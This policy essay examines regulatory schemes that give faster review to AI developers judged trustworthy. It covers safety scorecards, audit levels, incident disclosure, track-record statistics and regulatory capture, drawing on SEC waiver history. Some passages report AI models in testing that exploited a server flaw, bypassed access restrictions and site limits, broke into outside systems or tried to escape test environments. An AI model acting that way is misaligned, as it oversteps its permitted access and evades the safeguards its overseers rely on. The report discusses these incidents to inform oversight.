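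In English law, by contrast, equal treatment is not a separate ground for challenging official decisions, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018). Several companies had settled with the Office of Fair Trading in a tobacco price-fixing investigation, and the office had mistakenly assured one of them that it would benefit if another company won an appeal. When other companies did win, the office repaid the fine of the company it had assured but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without such an assurance. The court ruled for the regulator. It said unequal treatment may be evidence that a decision was irrational, but the office had a rational reason for its refusal, since it did not have to repeat its mistake at public expense.

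The judges worried that a free-standing duty of equality or fairness would be too vague to apply. A developer in the UK could still argue that a regulator had acted irrationally, broken a clear promise or misread its powers, but it would not win just by showing that a similar company got a faster review.

### A worked example

Suppose Congress required developers to submit their most advanced models to a new office before release. The office would have 10 days to review a model if the developer had passed a safety audit within the past year, and 60 days if it hadn't. A company that releases four models a year would wait up to 40 days in total if it had passed its audits, and up to 240 if it hadn't.

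This law would probably survive in an American court. The statute itself creates the two periods, so the office doesn't have to find the power elsewhere. A clean audit is a rational reason for a shorter review, any developer can try to get one, and the others can still release their models after a longer wait. Most of the legal danger lies in the details:

| Feature | Safer version | Version that could sink the scheme |
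|---|---|---|
| Source of the two periods | The statute | The office's own guidelines, under a general power to review models |
| Meaning of "clean" | Published standards for testing, security and reporting incidents | Whatever officials consider trustworthy |
| Who decides | The office, after checking the auditor's work | The auditor alone, especially one with ties to a rival |
| Developers that fail | See the unclassified findings, respond and try again | Learn only that they failed |
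| Named companies | None | One developer, with no expiry date or way to qualify |
| Criticism of the government | Doesn't affect the result | Counts against the developer |

The definition of a "clean" audit is probably the most important of these. If the standard required a developer to fix every serious weakness within 30 days, the office could check whether it had, and a judge could review the office's finding. If the standard were "a good safety culture", two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the office would struggle to explain why it had accepted one conclusion over the other. A developer with a clean audit could also sue if the office added conditions that aren't in the statute, such as lower prices for federal agencies.

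Congress would also need a rule for emergencies. If a developer with a clean audit had a serious accident, the office should be able to move it to the 60-day track immediately and could then give it a hearing within, say, two weeks. The D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing in Anthropic's case because it thought speed was necessary, but an office that used the emergency rule routinely would invite Judge Lin's objection that there was no emergency.

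The EU would have to justify the 50-day difference as well as the distinction between developers. If a clean audit saved reviewers only a week of work, the other six weeks would look like a penalty for not having one, and the EU would need to show that this penalty was a proportionate incentive to get audited. If Parliament had put the two periods in a statute, a UK court could not strike them down, but it could overturn an irrational decision about a particular developer.

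## How well an AI developer's trustworthiness can be measured

A court would probably let a regulator give faster reviews to developers that pass a safety audit, but the regulator would still need an audit that separates careful developers from careless ones. Several groups already grade AI developers, mostly from public documents. They broadly agree about which companies are ahead, but none has shown that a company with a better grade causes less harm.

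### Scorecards of company practice

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release and how the company protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts grade the companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

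In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three scores had each changed by less than 0.1 since the previous winter's edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), but xAI's had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. If a law had given privileges to every company with a C+, OpenAI would have lost them because of that 0.03 drop.

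The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It can't assess what they spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed. This is a serious gap, because even bank examiners who share written standards rate the same bank differently.

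Some of the indicators would also be unsuitable for a government, because a regulator that copied them would reward companies partly for agreeing with it. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The nonprofit SaferAI takes a narrower approach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 51%, so most could improve a lot by copying their rivals.

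SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score, so a company can see why it lost points. But the scores cover only what a company promises in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document on its testing, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this, but a regulator would need stricter rules about which companies a grader may assess.

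### Studies of promises kept

Another approach is to check whether companies do what they said they would. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

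The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting model weights. Companies earned points only for published evidence, so a zero doesn't mean that a company's security was bad. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and some had good reason to keep security details private.

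Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't produce any. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step toward a commitment even if the company also undermined it. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also ignored leaks and press reports, so journalists could have exposed a broken promise without affecting the company's score.

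The commitments were vague enough that careful readers disagreed about them. Two researchers scored every question separately and gave the same answer 75.6% of the time, so they differed on about seven of the 30 questions for a typical company. They settled these disagreements by discussing them with their coauthors. But the final scores of OpenAI and Meta differed by only five questions, so a different pair of scorers might have ranked some companies differently.

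A company can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's original safety framework committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different version. The Future of Life Institute says the new version only requires the company to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and in July 2025 Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those limits.

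A company may have good reasons for such a change, for instance if an old rule was distorting its safety work. But a regulator that compared a company's conduct only with the current text would find no breach in any of these cases. The regulator would need to keep the old versions and ask the company to justify each change.

### Whether the scores agree and what they predict

Five of the nine companies in the index also appear in at least one of the other two studies:

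| | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Wang and colleagues (end of 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Not included |

The rankings are similar. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, and the rankings differ only in the order of companies next to each other. However, the three studies are not independent. All of them rely heavily on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. If a company writes well about safety but practices it badly, all three studies could rate it too highly.

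The ratings also agree less about companies in the middle of the table. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, whereas the other ratings also count factors such as published safety research. Both rankings may be correct for what they measure, but a regulator would have to choose one, and that choice would determine which company got the faster review.

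None of these studies tests whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. Stelling and colleagues say only that if better frameworks reduce risk, the possible improvement is large. Bank ratings have better support because researchers have compared them with bank failures.

The recent evidence on AI developers is hard to interpret. In July 2026, the index ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, and both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. These incidents don't prove that the grades are wrong, because the two companies had some of the most capable models, tested them for hacking and told the public what happened. A lower-ranked company might have had similar incidents and either missed them or not disclosed them.

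### What an audit can establish

Auditors with access to a company's models, records and staff could settle many questions that public documents can't. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 coauthors, proposes four levels of assurance. The cost estimates are rough:

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
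| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

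Auditors had already carried out early versions of level 1 when the paper appeared. The paper estimated that level 2 would be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and that the top two levels might be possible in 2027.

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which is a problem for a trusted-firm scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends higher levels where companies have strong reasons to cut corners, and a promise of faster approvals is such a reason. German banks reported less risk once lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold, and a level 1 audit would probably not catch a developer that similarly underreported its risks.

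Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to the paper, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. The law imagined earlier, which gave a developer faster reviews for a year after an audit, would often rely on findings about a model the developer had already replaced. The paper recommends periodically examining slow-changing matters such as management, automatically monitoring fast-changing ones, and letting a finding lapse when the facts behind it change.

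It is also unclear who would assess developers. ARI says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers today. The index's experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

### Incident records and the cost of disclosure

Incidents seem like more objective evidence than frameworks or audits because whether something went wrong is a matter of fact, but most incidents inside a developer become known only if the developer looks for them and reports them. The index added an indicator for serious incidents in 2026, and its reviewers used it to mark down companies that had scored well on safety benchmarks.

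For example, Anthropic reported on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude had also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

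The report made Anthropic look worse than developers that had published nothing. Engadget ran a story with an unflattering headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had found its July incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A developer that had not reviewed its test runs would have had no such incidents to report, even if some had occurred.

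Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One reviews 90% of its logs and finds nine, while the other reviews 10% and finds one. If a regulator ranks them by the number of incidents they find, it will rate the less watchful developer as more trustworthy and give the other a reason to search less. The FDA had the same difficulty with software defects, because careful companies find more of them.

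A regulator could reduce the problem by asking each company how much of its activity it reviews, or by having outsiders search a sample of the logs. It could also judge self-reported incidents more leniently. But it shouldn't simply reward disclosure, because the company still chooses what to disclose and how to describe it. Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are sensible reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't check whether the impact really was minimal.

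A company's response to an incident may be better evidence of its trustworthiness than the incident itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, then blocks the action and alerts a person. An inspector could test whether this system works without deciding how much blame the company deserves for the original failure.

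### How little a clean record proves

Even if every company reported every incident, a clean record would prove little, because developers release so few models. Suppose each release has the same chance p of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. Then

chance of no incidents in n releases = (1 − p)^n

After n clean releases, we can ask how high p could be without making such a record very unlikely. If we rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, the highest remaining value is

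p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Releases without a serious incident | Failure rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer that releases four major models a year would take five years to reach 20 releases. Even if none of them caused a serious incident, that record would be consistent with a true rate of about one serious incident in every seven releases. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a serious incident, or 750 years.

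A clean record also does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 1% chance of a serious incident per release, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. A careful developer has an 82% chance of completing 20 releases without a serious incident, and a careless one has a 36% chance. A regulator that sees 20 clean releases should therefore be about 70% confident that the developer is careful, up from 50%.

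Smaller failures happen more often than disasters, so a regulator could learn more from them. With 141,000 test runs, a developer can estimate quite precisely how often a model tries to leave its test environment. Still, nobody knows how well such failures predict a disaster, and a model might behave differently outside the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from release to release, which is unrealistic for AI. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 per run. A safe record with less capable chatbots is weak evidence of how a developer will handle a model with these abilities.

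### Whether Performance Track found good performers

The EPA had far more data when it chose members for Performance Track, its program for outstanding facilities, but the results were still mixed. Members had to have a system for managing their environmental impact, reach out to the public, comply with the law and commit to further improvements. The EPA accepted about 75% of applicants, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007).

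The Inspector General compared a random sample of members with their industries. Most had better than average records on legal compliance and toxic releases, but some had worse. Only two of 30 sampled members had met all their environmental commitments. The EPA had encouraged members to set ambitious goals that they might miss, so the missed commitments are weaker evidence of poor performance than they seem. But setting goals this way also meant that the public couldn't tell from a member's commitments what it would achieve.

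The members' compliance records are harder to excuse. The EPA's database listed 500 facilities as members, though the program counted 417. Of the 500, about a quarter had received a notice of violation in the previous five years, and 40 had paid penalties totaling about $6 million. The EPA had removed members for failing to file reports or for weak management systems, but by August 2006 it had never asked one to leave over violations. The program also couldn't distinguish violations that members had disclosed from those that inspectors had found, so it had no good way to credit members for honesty.

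Earlier research by Coglianese and Nash, which the EPA Office of Inspector General summarizes, helps explain what went wrong. The EPA's screening partly worked, since accepted applicants had better environmental records than rejected ones. But members did no better than similar facilities that had never applied. The program had picked the better applicants, who were not necessarily the best performers in their industries. A voluntary scheme for AI developers could likewise miss careful companies that don't apply.

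Members were also a low priority for routine inspections. This saved time, but it gave officials fewer chances to discover that a facility no longer deserved trust. A member's record could then improve just because officials inspected the facility less often.

### When a rough measure is enough

Supporters of trusted-firm schemes can reply that a regulator doesn't need a precise measure if trust brings only small benefits and the regulator can withdraw it quickly. In the imaginary industry of 20 firms described earlier, a regulator using a test that was right 80% of the time trusted 12.8 reliable firms and 0.8 unreliable ones on average, a ratio of 16 to 1. Trusting the firms that pass is therefore worthwhile if the harm from one wrongly trusted firm is less than 16 times the benefit from one rightly trusted firm.

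That condition is easy to meet if trusted developers only file fewer routine reports. It almost certainly isn't if they can skip a test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because skipping the test would save a few weeks but could lead to many deaths. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that cheaper audits may be appropriate where mistakes would be less severe.

Withdrawing trust from a company quickly helps only if the regulator notices the problem in time and the harm is reversible, so it doesn't help with models whose weights are already public. The regulator would also have to keep collecting evidence from the companies it trusts, which would use up some of the time the scheme was meant to save.

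Small benefits also may not lead companies to change their behavior. Coglianese and Nash found that the prospect of joining Performance Track didn't necessarily motivate facilities to improve their environmental performance. A developer is similarly unlikely to pay $1 million for a level 2 audit just to file two fewer reports a year.

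## Whether trusted-firm schemes protect established companies

A developer would be more willing to pay for an audit if the audit let it release every model 50 days sooner. But a benefit that large could also favor established companies, which have track records that newcomers lack, can more easily afford to prove they are reliable, and may influence the officials who decide what counts as proof. They could have the first two advantages even under an impartial regulator. If they gain by influencing officials, that may be regulatory capture, though such allegations are hard to prove.

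### Records and costs

Under the imaginary law with 10-day and 60-day reviews, a developer with four releases a year waits a total of 40 days if it has a clean audit and 240 if it doesn't. If a trusted developer and a newcomer finish equally good models on the same day, the trusted developer can sell its model for 50 days before the newcomer's reaches the market. Over four such releases, the trusted developer would be ahead for 200 days of the year. If auditors had to see two years of releases before calling a developer clean, the newcomer would face this 50-day disadvantage eight times before it could qualify.

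Small startups would mostly avoid the wait, because laws with size tiers don't cover them. A company would start waiting only when it grew past the threshold, which is also when it would begin to threaten the leading companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies might try to keep their models just below a computing threshold. A fixed threshold also starts to cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. California's legislators addressed this by limiting an earlier bill, SB 1047, to models that cost at least $100 million to train.

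The cost of proving trustworthiness is also an obstacle, especially for small developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 5% for one that takes in $20 million. If the smaller company doesn't apply, the regulator never finds out how careful it is. Most German banks never sought approval to use their own risk models, mainly because of the expense.

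### What would prove capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A few companies gain a lot from a rule that does this, while each of their customers loses too little to organize against it, so officials hear mostly from the companies. The paper argues that AI regulation is especially prone to this kind of capture because the technology changes quickly, developers know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

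Regulators can be captured without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural form of capture, in which an industry's ideas come to dominate. For example, an official who learned about AI testing mostly from the leading developers might sincerely believe that their methods are the only responsible ones.

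Under Stigler's theory, any rule that helps a large company can look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). To show capture, a critic must say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good and may be worth repairing.

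### Seasoned issuers in securities law

Since 2005, American securities law has had a trusted-firm scheme that selects companies by both size and conduct. A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff may review the documents before the registration takes effect, which can take many months, according to Cooley's *The Nuts & Bolts of Settling with SEC's Enforcement*. A "well-known seasoned issuer", or WKSI, can skip this review. Its registration takes effect as soon as it files, so it can sell securities when market conditions suit it. It can also talk to investors more freely before filing and pay its registration fees at the time of each offering.

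To qualify, a company must either have at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors or have sold at least $1 billion of bonds or similar securities in the past three years. It must also have a good reporting record. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg explain in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that the SEC used size as a rough sign that investors and analysts already had plenty of information about a company.

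A company loses the status for three years if it is convicted of certain crimes or becomes subject to certain fraud orders, because the SEC considers its disclosures less reliable. But the SEC can waive the penalty for "good cause". Under the SEC's *Statement on Well-Known Seasoned Issuer Waivers* (2011), which its staff replaced in 2014, a company would probably get a waiver if the fraud didn't involve its disclosures about itself, even if the fraud was deliberate. If a company had misled its own investors unintentionally, the staff would consider how far it had fixed the problem, how much losing the status would hurt it, and how important it was to the markets, a factor that favors large companies.

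### Who gets the waivers

In *Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja*, Velikonja (2019) told Congress about her study of waivers from this and related penalties. Large financial firms received almost 82% of the waivers between July 2003 and December 2014, though they made up less than 4% of the defendants in SEC cases.

Knight objected that the study had no data on how many waivers companies had requested, and without that we can't tell whether the SEC favored large ones. The objection is fair for the 82% figure, because many small defendants may never have needed a waiver. But Velikonja also found that financial firms owned by public companies almost always got a waiver when they were disqualified, and the objection explains that finding less well. Knight cites a statement by Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, that the agency had recently approved only about half the requests for two types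 of waiver. The SEC may have become stricter by then. Refusals are also hard to count, because a company can withdraw its request when it expects to lose. Credit Suisse did so after SEC staff warned that they would probably refuse, according to a Reuters report cited in *The SEC "Waivers" Debate* (2015).

Large firms might deserve more waivers if they were less likely to offend again, or if disqualifying them would hurt innocent people. Velikonja found mixed evidence on repeat offenses and little evidence of harm to innocent people. In 2009 Bank of America refused to settle a case over its purchase of Merrill Lynch unless it got a waiver, insisting it could not operate without one, and the SEC gave in. When the bank lost its status in October 2014, it was not harmed. Velikonja concludes that large firms get waivers because they would otherwise refuse to settle.

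She also says that ordinary shelf registration is only slightly slower than automatic registration. If so, the SEC could safely have refused more waivers, and automatic registration gives large companies less of an advantage than its critics fear.

In *Dissenting Statement in the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG, Regarding WKSI*, Commissioner Kara Stein objected to a waiver the SEC granted Deutsche Bank in May 2015. A subsidiary had been convicted of manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and this was the bank's third such waiver in eight years. Stein pointed out that all 12 WKSI waivers since August 2013 had gone to large financial institutions, and repeated her earlier fear that some firms were "too big to bar". This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because only large companies can have WKSI status. Her better argument is that the SEC had not granted these waivers for criminal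 misconduct until September 2013. Less than three weeks after the Deutsche Bank decision, the SEC granted waivers to five more banks that had pleaded guilty over currency manipulation, and Stein dissented again in *Dissenting Statement Regarding Certain Waivers Granted by the Commission* (2015).

White defended the policy in a speech that March. She said the staff asked whether a company could carry out the particular activity responsibly in future, and would refuse a waiver to a company of any size if they decided it could not, according to LexBlog's *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers* (2015). On this view, a bank whose traders rigged an interest rate may still report its own finances honestly. Stein thought it defied common sense to grant a waiver whenever the crime was "unrelated" to the privilege, according to Sidley. She added that the LIBOR fraud affected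 what investors learned about Deutsche Bank, because it made the bank look more profitable and creditworthy than it was.

An AI regulator would face the same question if a developer with good safety tests lied to its customers about privacy. White's approach makes sense if safety testing and customer privacy involve different people and controls, but less sense if senior managers tolerated the lie, since they also oversee the safety reports.

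The evidence that large firms captured the waiver process is suggestive but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Bank of America acted deliberately to get its waiver, and the SEC departed from its own rule that offenders lose the privilege. But the SEC got a settlement without a trial, which may have been good for the public, and nobody has shown that the waivers led to more fraud against investors.

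### Changes to the scheme since 2019

In 2019 the SEC let companies submit a settlement offer and a waiver request together. A draft House bill that year would instead have required the commissioners to decide on waivers themselves after a public hearing, and to ignore the direct cost to the company of losing its privileges. Velikonja supported the bill because it would have separated the question of punishment from the question of future risk.

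The SEC stopped considering settlement offers and waiver requests together under President Biden and resumed doing so on September 26, 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy*. If the SEC now accepts a settlement but refuses the waiver, the company typically has five business days to decide whether to go ahead with the settlement, JD Supra reports. Companies can therefore learn the consequences of a settlement before committing to it, but large companies can also bargain for their status again, as Bank of America did.

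In November 2025 the industry group SIFMA asked for waivers to take effect automatically unless the SEC objects within 10 business days, according to Harnisch's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Reform Waiver Process for Disqualifications*. SIFMA's *Reforming the SEC's Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets* (2025) calls the current process opaque and unpredictable. Under the proposal, an understaffed SEC would grant waivers to firms it had not decided to trust.

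In May 2026 the SEC proposed to drop the size test for American companies. A company listed on a stock exchange could use automatic registration if it had been filing reports for at least a year and was up to date. Juarez and colleagues report that about 4,114 companies would qualify, more than three times as many as now. Companies with recent fraud cases would still be ineligible. The SEC reasons that anyone can now read a small company's reports online, so size is no longer a useful sign of how much investors know about a company.

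The SEC's proposed reforms would remove much of the advantage that large companies have. A recently listed company worth $30 million could use shelf registration on the same terms as one worth billions, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework*, though it would have to wait a year for automatic shelf registration. The SEC estimates that moving to the short registration form saves a company $388,106 per filing, which is about 1.3% of the value of a $30 million company but less than 0.06% of the value of a $700 million one.

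However, investors may get less protection, because new public companies are often still learning to report properly. The SEC is unlikely to finish the rules before 2027, according to White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026).

### How much AI companies influence their regulators

The evidence on AI is thinner. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 pointed to influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that only large companies could meet. The interviews are informed opinion about how influence works and don't measure how often it changed a law.

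Later research has looked for subtler influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that the participants shared. This method can identify ideas that favor the industry, but senators may have held them before any company testified. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies also use the language of AI safety to resist oversight.

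The sharpest dispute is over licensing. After Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licenses to the Senate in 2023, critics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leading developers of seeking rules that would shut out open-source rivals. Meta published open models, so it had a stake too. Altman replied that the rules should apply only above a high level of capability and leave startups and open-source projects alone.

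OpenAI's other lobbying doesn't show whether it wanted regulation mainly as a barrier to rivals. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the company had pressed the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. A company seeking a barrier might have welcomed both measures, but a company can also support strict rules in general and oppose any that would bind it soon.

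Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, results matter more than motives, but Congress has not passed a licensing law whose results anyone could examine. The government's informal controls on model releases in 2026 fell hardest on Anthropic and OpenAI, which we would not expect if those companies had designed them. Established developers would have more reason to lobby over a trusted-firm scheme than over a general license, because the scheme could give them lighter rules than their rivals.

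### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to let newcomers qualify without a record. The FDA planned to do this with Level 1 of precertification, which relied on a company's internal practices. An AI regulator could give a newcomer with a clean audit a 25-day review during its first two years, and check its models more closely after release. The newcomer would wait 100 days a year instead of 240. The usual objection, that practices are weaker evidence than results, has less force here because even 20 clean releases are weak evidence of how careful a developer is. A regulator that demanded a long record would therefore protect established developers without learning much about them.

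Published criteria would let a newcomer prepare before applying, which it can't do under the White House's unpublished framework. They would also let outsiders check whether a rule unduly favors one company's methods. But if the leading developers wrote the criteria, publishing them would only formalize those developers' advantage. The regulator should therefore also consult smaller developers and independent researchers, and accept different methods that reach the same level of safety.

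If a company loses its trusted status automatically, officials can't excuse it because it is important, but the SEC's experience shows that a generous waiver rule can undo this safeguard. Some waivers are necessary, because automatic penalties can fall on companies that weren't responsible for the misconduct. Under one SEC rule, a private equity firm's misconduct can disqualify businesses in which it owns only a minority stake. Officials who aren't negotiating a settlement with the company should decide on waivers, publish their reasons and disregard the harm to the company from losing its status. A developer should lose its status for hiding an incident or lying about it, but not simply for having one, since that would discourage developers from looking for incidents.

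Expiry dates make a company prove itself again before its record becomes too old, which might have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. But renewal costs money, and a yearly $1 million audit is a bigger burden for a small developer than for a large one. The regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue and use them to pay for audits of smaller companies.

An independent appeal helps a company that officials wrongly distrust, but it doesn't correct the mistake when they wrongly trust a rival, because the rival won't appeal. Letting competitors challenge each other's status would address this problem, but established developers could then use their lawyers to delay every newcomer. It would be safer to have an inspector general regularly audit a random sample of trusted companies. Such audits exposed many of the weaknesses in the OSHA and EPA programs.

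A regulator can also reduce the value of trusted status by hiring enough reviewers to speed up the ordinary track. If the 60-day review took 20 days, a newcomer with four releases would wait 40 days a year longer than a trusted developer, instead of 200. Extra reviewers seem to have narrowed the gap between drug companies at the FDA. But a developer would then have less reason to pay for an audit, which would save it only 10 days per release.
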